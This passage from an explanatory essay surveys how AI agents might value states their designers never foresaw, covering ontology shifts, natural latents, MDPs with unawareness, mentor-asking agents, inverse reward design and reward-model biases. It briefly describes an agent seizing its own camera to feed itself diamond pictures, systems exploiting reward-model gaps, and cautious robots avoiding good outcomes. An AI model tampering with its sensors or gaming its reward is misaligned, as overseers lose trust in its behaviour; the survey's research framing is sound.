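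The objection is therefore right that an agent need never face an undefined utility. But connecting the goal to the world is still difficult, and the programmers now have to do it in advance, without knowing which model will turn out to be true.

### Keeping the old concepts

Perhaps an agent could use any model to make predictions but assign value only in terms of its original concepts. Dai thinks people do roughly this. Our everyday model contains ourselves, other people and inanimate things, and our preferences seem to be about those. When we learn physics, we keep the old model instead of rewriting our preferences in terms of particles, and we use the new formulas in the few cases where they help. We therefore never have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain.

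He doubts that this will always work. It requires clear boundaries between persons and non-persons and between one person and another, so it might fail if people could make countless copies of themselves or merge their minds. He also says there may be no principled way to translate human values into a physical ontology, which would leave us not much better off than the robot that crashed.

An agent that keeps its old concepts still needs a way to tell when they apply. Another commenter on Dai's post suggests using the process that already connects them to the world. One process turns the world into the agent's everyday picture of it, and another turns that picture into a judgement of value. Applying one after the other assigns a value to the world directly, however physics describes it. This has the same form as de Blanc's method, with the agent's own perception in place of the map φ.

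But perception is sometimes wrong, and the joined process counts anything that looks like a diamond as a diamond. *Ontology Identification* similarly points out that an agent that wants pictures of diamonds could take control of its own camera and feed it those pictures.

The old concepts may also give no answer in cases that nobody had to consider before. Someone who defined carbon before the discovery of neutrons had no reason to say whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. *Ontology Identification* compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds, and then they find that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have only some of them. If we redefine "person" in terms of parts of the brain, our definition will determine how much chimpanzees matter, even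 if we didn't intend it to. Translating a goal can therefore require decisions about what is valuable that the old goal doesn't settle.

### When a concept is sure to carry over

More recently, in *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which concepts can survive a change of model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them by different hidden quantities. They ask when Alice can be certain that the value of Bob's quantity is enough to work out the value of hers, whatever quantity Bob uses.

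Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Suppose the gas has settled to a uniform temperature, and consider several chunks of it that are far apart. Once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about one chunk from the detailed state of the others. We can also work out the temperature from any single chunk. Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity with both properties a natural latent, and they prove that these are exactly the quantities for which Alice has her guarantee.

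In the proof, whatever Bob uses to explain the connection between the chunks must contain all the information they share. Each chunk reveals the temperature, so the temperature is part of that information, and Bob's quantity must determine it. The second property is also necessary, because Bob could use the detailed state of one chunk as his hidden quantity, and Alice's guarantee would then fail unless that chunk alone were enough to work out hers. The results hold approximately when the two properties hold approximately.

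This is encouraging for de Blanc's first example. If the programmers had defined the goal by temperature rather than the movement of atoms, the agent might still find temperature in the quantum model. But the theorem assumes that the two models make the same predictions, whereas an agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better. The models don't have to agree about everything, though, and agreement about thermometer readings in different parts of the region might be enough. The theorem also shows only that the new model determines the temperature, so the agent would still have to find out how to calculate it.

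Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist, and it is far from clear that "pain" or "person" would qualify. Even when a concept carries over to the new model, it keeps only its old value. If the new model reveals differences between states at the same temperature, the agent will be indifferent to those differences, but the theorem gives no reason to think that its designers would be. The wider problem remains open. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still raises the question of what to do in an environment where the definition of the state of the world may change over time.

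### Are ontological crises a special problem?

One could accept all of this and still argue that ontological crises don't need separate treatment. An agent may behave badly in any conditions its designers did not prepare it for, whether or not its ontology changes. If its values carry over well to ordinary new situations, perhaps they will also carry over to a new ontology.

Stuart Armstrong works on how an agent should extend its concepts to situations where they no longer clearly apply. In an interview for AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says that an increase in an AI system's capabilities can be seen as a change, presumably for the better, in its model of the world. If so, a system that becomes more capable would have to reinterpret its goals repeatedly, even if it never made a discovery in physics.

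Other work also suggests that changes of ontology will be routine. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that is smaller than its world has to use rough models of things like tables and chairs, and switch to more accurate ones as needed. *Ontology Identification* predicts that an agent would find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered physics more fundamental than quantum fields, and that this earlier change could already break the link between its goal and its representation of diamonds.

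If small changes are common, designers will get practice with them, but success with small changes may be poor evidence about larger ones. Designers could test Dai's robot in a hundred houses full of unfamiliar furniture, but its utility function would still receive a list of objects with shapes and colours each time. The tests wouldn't show what the function does with a list of particles. Armstrong himself says that with extreme changes of ontology it can be really unclear what the agent ought to do.

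## Where could an artificial agent get the value of a state its designers did not foresee?

Karni and Vierø take the utility of a new outcome from the decision maker's posterior preferences, which an economist can find out by offering her choices. The designer of an artificial agent can't use its posterior preferences as evidence in this way, because she has to design them. Suppose she writes a program to choose between the two medicines, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0, and the program then learns of the side effect. She could check whether it ranks the side effect above a 35% chance of success, but the result depends on how she programmed it to treat outcomes that aren't on its list. It will switch to the old medicine if it gives them all 0, and keep prescribing the new one if it gives them all 0.9. Both versions can satisfy Karni and Vierø's axioms, so she can't use the axioms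 or the check to decide which version to write.

The designer's own posterior preferences, or the patient's, would be a better guide, but nobody has these yet. When the designer writes the program, she is as unaware of the side effect as the agent is, and the agent may have to act on the discovery before anyone else hears of it. The value therefore has to come from another source, such as the environment or an adviser, which might supply it when the agent meets the new state. The agent might also infer something about the value from what its designers were trying to achieve. Or the designers might train a model of human preferences in advance and use it to evaluate new states.

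### Rewards that arrive with the new state

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to collect more. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each move. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends this model to agents that don't know all the states or actions.

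They thought unknown states would cause no major problems, because an agent that reaches one can learn about it by standard methods. They were more interested in unknown actions. For example, a humanoid robot with more than twenty degrees of freedom can make a huge number of movements, but only a few help it walk over uneven rocks. They therefore gave the agent a special action, "explore", which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action.

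Whether the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible depends on how fast its chance of a discovery declines. Let D(t) be the chance that attempt t succeeds when one action remains to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. If no single attempt is certain to succeed, and the missing action would improve the agent's reward, the agent can learn to act near-optimally only if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is infinite. Suppose D(t) is 1/(t + 1)², which has a finite sum. The probability of having found nothing after t attempts is then (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is 0.75 after one attempt, 0.55 after nine and 0.505 after ninety-nine, and never falls below a half. If the chance stayed at 1 in 100 for every attempt, the agent would almost certainly find the action eventually.

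In this example the agent knows the reward of the missing action but not what the action is. Halpern and colleagues compare the agent to a mathematician who knows how much a proof of a famous conjecture would be worth. By contrast, the patient who has just heard of c3 knows what she has found but not what it is worth to her.

Their learning method treats any action the agent hasn't tried often enough as if it earned the largest possible reward. The agent therefore tries the action and either collects a high reward or learns that the reward is lower. This effectively puts u(x), the utility of the unknown, at the top of the scale, whereas Grant and Quiggin's precautionary rule puts bad surprises below the bottom.

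The agent learns the reward function from experience, but the function covers every state and action from the start, including those the agent is unaware of. This is realistic for a video game, where the programmers have already decided how many points a hidden room is worth, but not for a side effect that nobody has thought of. The model also has two rewards for exploring, one for when the agent discovers something and one for when it doesn't, but neither gives a value to the thing discovered. They represent the thrill of a discovery and the time lost without one, so they resemble Karni and Vierø's excitement about the unknown.

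A later paper, *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), applies the model to humanoid robots whose states and movements are continuous. It too is about finding useful actions rather than deciding what counts as useful.

### An expert who names the missing variable

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, give the agent a teacher. In their opening example, which is close to the patient's case, an agent prescribes a drug and a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient has a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful.

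The agent describes each state by a list of variables, such as whether it is raining. It starts out aware of only some of the relevant variables and actions, and it can't observe a variable it is unaware of. The expert knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake, but speaks up only when the agent is doing badly enough. Even then, the expert says only that some other action would have been better in the last step.

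An expert's advice can be enough to show an agent that it is missing a variable. Suppose the expert recommends the old medicine for one patient and the new medicine for another, and the two patients look identical to the agent. The recommendations contradict each other given the variables the agent knows, so it asks which variable differed between the patients, and the expert names a gene. The agent also asks for help if two states that look the same to it yield different rewards, since no reward function over its current variables could produce both.

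After a discovery, the agent keeps most of what it has learnt. In the experiments, it multiplied the probabilities of its old hypotheses about which variables influence which by 0.9 and gave the remaining 0.1 to hypotheses that involve the new variable. This preserves the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities, and Innes and Lascarides cite Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism as the general idea. The agent assumes that the new variable does not affect value until later rewards show otherwise. An agent that has just heard of the gene would at first value treating a carrier the same as treating anyone else.

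They tested the method on two standard problems. In Coffee Robot, a robot has to buy coffee and take it to its owner, and it gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. There are 6 yes-or-no variables and 4 actions, giving 256 combinations of state and action. The robot was initially aware of only one variable, whether the owner has coffee, and one action, moving. On average over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, it learnt the best policy faster than a version that discarded its estimates at each discovery. With a more tolerant expert, it learnt a slightly worse policy, because it was doing well enough that the expert never mentioned the umbrella.

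The other problem, Factory, has 774,144 combinations. The agent has to shape, paint and connect parts, and earns more if the quality of the product matches the demand. It began with connecting parts as its only goal, but here too it converged on optimal behaviour over 10,000 steps.

In both problems the agent receives its reward when it enters a state, and the reward depends on the full list of variables. The expert names a variable that matters but never says how much it matters. The published description of the Factory problem already set the value of quality, so the value of every state the agent discovers comes from that description. The pharmacologist's case has no such description. She can point out the gene, but the agent will learn that the harm is bad only if someone has made harm lower its reward.

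### Asking before acting

An agent that learns a new state's value from the reward it receives there may learn it too late. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. An optimistic agent will try one of them and may have no chance to use what it learns.

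Their agent can ask a mentor to demonstrate what he would do in the current state. It asks when that state is unlike those it has met before. The method assumes that knowledge transfers well between similar states and less well as states become less similar, which they call local generalization. Under this and some standard assumptions, they prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor goes to zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks questions. This holds with infinitely many states and errors that can't be undone.

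Asking the mentor for help has to make the agent very safe at each step, because small risks accumulate. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), which introduced the mentor model, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

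The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If similarity between states depends on n measurements, the bound on the total shortfall grows with time T as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as long when n is 1, and about four million times as long when n is 10.

The agent learns an action from its mentor, not a utility, and the guarantee compares the agent only with the mentor. If the mentor is a doctor who has never heard of a side effect, an agent that prescribes what he would prescribe still counts as a success. The agent also has to notice when it should ask, but it can't distinguish two patients who differ only in a gene nobody tests for. The local generalization assumption excludes such cases because it requires that patients who look alike should get similar treatment.

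### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) starts from the designer's purpose. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and writes a reward function that works well there. The robot then meets lava, which she forgot about. If it follows her function literally, it may drive into the lava.

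They propose that the robot treat the function she wrote as evidence about the one she had in mind. Designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the settings they are thinking of, so

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × the true reward that a robot following the stated reward would earn in training).

The number β expresses how good a designer we take Alice to be. Given β and Alice's choice, the robot can use Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over true reward functions. Training included no lava, so a function that penalises lava and one that rewards it would have led to the same behaviour there. Alice's choice is therefore equally strong evidence for both, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

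To see how this affects a choice, suppose that each step on the target is worth 1, each step on dirt 0.1 and each step on grass −0.2, which are the values the paper uses in its harder tests. (The routes and the lava values here are invented.) The robot has ten steps. The direct route takes three steps on dirt and one on lava, and leaves six on the target. The detour takes six steps on dirt and leaves four on the target. The robot considers three possible values for lava:

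| | lava is −3 | lava is 0 | lava is +3 | worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct route | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| detour | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

If the three values are equally likely, the direct route has a higher expected reward (6.3) than the detour (4.6), so a robot that maximised expected reward would go through the lava despite its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

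In this example the robot acts as if lava had a utility of −3. Worst-case planning is then the same as giving the unknown a low utility, and someone still has to decide how low. The direct route is better if lava is worth more than −1.7. If the robot had considered only values between −1 and 1, the direct route's worst case would have been 5.3 and the robot would have driven into the lava. Its caution therefore depends on a range that somebody chose beforehand, and training can't correct that range because it contained no lava. With the wider range, DiGiovanni's rule would leave the two routes unranked, whereas the robot chooses by the lowest value in the range.

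The worst case also depends on where we put zero. Suppose we measure each route by how much better it is than the direct one. The direct route then scores 0 whatever lava is worth, and the detour scores 1.3, −1.7 or −4.7. The detour's worst case is below 0, so the robot now chooses the lava, even though Alice's wishes haven't changed. Moving zero doesn't change which route has the highest expected utility, but a worst-case rule needs a reference point. The researchers tried several, including the robot's starting position, and got the best results by comparing routes with average conditions in training.

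The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simple version of the experiment, the robot could detect lava but had no reliable information about its value. In the harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 readings for each square, and Alice's reward function came from 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. In the harder version, it did so because many reward functions fitted the training examples equally well but gave lava different values.

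All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of these labels, and there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava square on a map as a target. De Blanc's mapping between models has the same weakness, since it treats every new state as a mixture of old ones. A robot can be cautious about something unforeseen only if its description of the world can distinguish that thing from the things its designers foresaw.

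This caution is more selective than a single low u(x), because the robot stays confident about terrain that Alice tested. But it can't distinguish bad surprises from good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expected that robots would need to go back to the designer with questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same inference. In the tests of *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), agents still unsure of the true reward took very safe routes that earned much less, and tended to stay near where they started. Alice can vouch for the values of grass and dirt because she saw how the robot behaved on them. The robot's caution only gives her time to supply a value for lava, which nobody has vouched for.

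### Models of human preferences

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and can then score any response, so even a new case gets a value. But the score for a case unlike the training examples is an extrapolation, and it has the same form as any other score.

There is some reason for optimism about such extrapolation. *Centaur* (2024) fine-tuned a language model on 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. The resulting model predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models in almost every experiment, and its predictions also held up in entirely new domains. A designer could describe the side effect to a model like this and get a forecast of people's posterior preferences. But someone would first have to be able to describe the side effect, and the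 model predicts what people choose, including their mistakes, rather than what they would approve of on reflection.

Later work on reward models has been less encouraging. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a reward model matched human preferences 72.3% of the time on familiar kinds of prompt and response. Replacing some words in the responses with random ones reduced this to 65.69%. Scores also varied much more on unfamiliar data. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can follow the preferences of different users. They wrote four responses in different styles for each prompt and had 24 models pick the one that suited a given user. The best model succeeded 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

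These figures may understate the difficulty, because training a system on a reward model's scores changes the responses the model has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result a reward-model generalization gap, meaning that the model predicts preferences less accurately for the trained system's responses than for those people originally compared. Training favours high-scoring responses, so it can lead the system to unusual ones that score well because no human comparison covered them.

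When the preference comparisons don't cover an outcome, something else must determine its score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trace part of that score to the language model from which developers build the reward model. They describe two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

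They then studied ten leading reward models with 54 such prompts and lists of words that psychologists had classified. Models built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized and already present in Gemma and Llama before they became reward models. It reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, and it was hard to remove with more data.

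The two reward models are much like two patients who agree about every act before a discovery and then value the side effect differently. The difference between the models comes from pretraining, because the preference data don't favor either one. Neither the people who supplied the comparisons nor the developer endorsed "Freedom" over "Love", and the developer may not have known that the choice of base model would affect the answer. One-word answers are very different from new diseases, but the same thing could happen wherever the data don't determine a value.

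Designers can try to prepare an agent for unforeseen states by teaching it the reasons behind people's preferences. *GIFT* (2026) gives the example of a robot that watches people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot might learn to avoid laptops, when the people wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water damages. Both rules fit the demonstrations, but only the second would make the robot keep a glass of water away from a camera. *GIFT* therefore bases the reward on the person's underlying intention. This helps with new objects that an existing intention covers, much as Lancaster's characteristics help with new goods, but not with an outcome that matters for a reason nobody has had before.

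*MoralReason* (2025) trains language models to apply a whole moral theory, starting from 680 ambiguous scenarios. On scenarios outside the training set, scores for agreement with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. A model can evidently apply a principle to cases it hasn't seen. But since the same training works for rival theories, its success gives no reason to prefer one theory's verdicts to another's. Whoever picks the theory has to vouch for its verdicts in cases they haven't considered.

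Disagreement between models can at least help designers find places where a value is missing. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading language models on more than 300,000 conflicts between values. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated their developers' written specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers suggest using such cases to find and repair gaps in the specifications. Alice's robot detected the lava in a similar way, because functions that fitted the training examples gave different answers. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may share a bias. The test is also limited to conflicts that a person has thought of or a program has generated.

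A fixed reward model gets worse if people's preferences change, or if new people have preferences that its training data did not include, until its developers retrain it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that adjusts its scores from a few examples of the new preferences, without retraining. This could shorten the delay between discovering an outcome and having a usable value for it. But the examples must come from people who already know about the outcome and have decided what they think of it.
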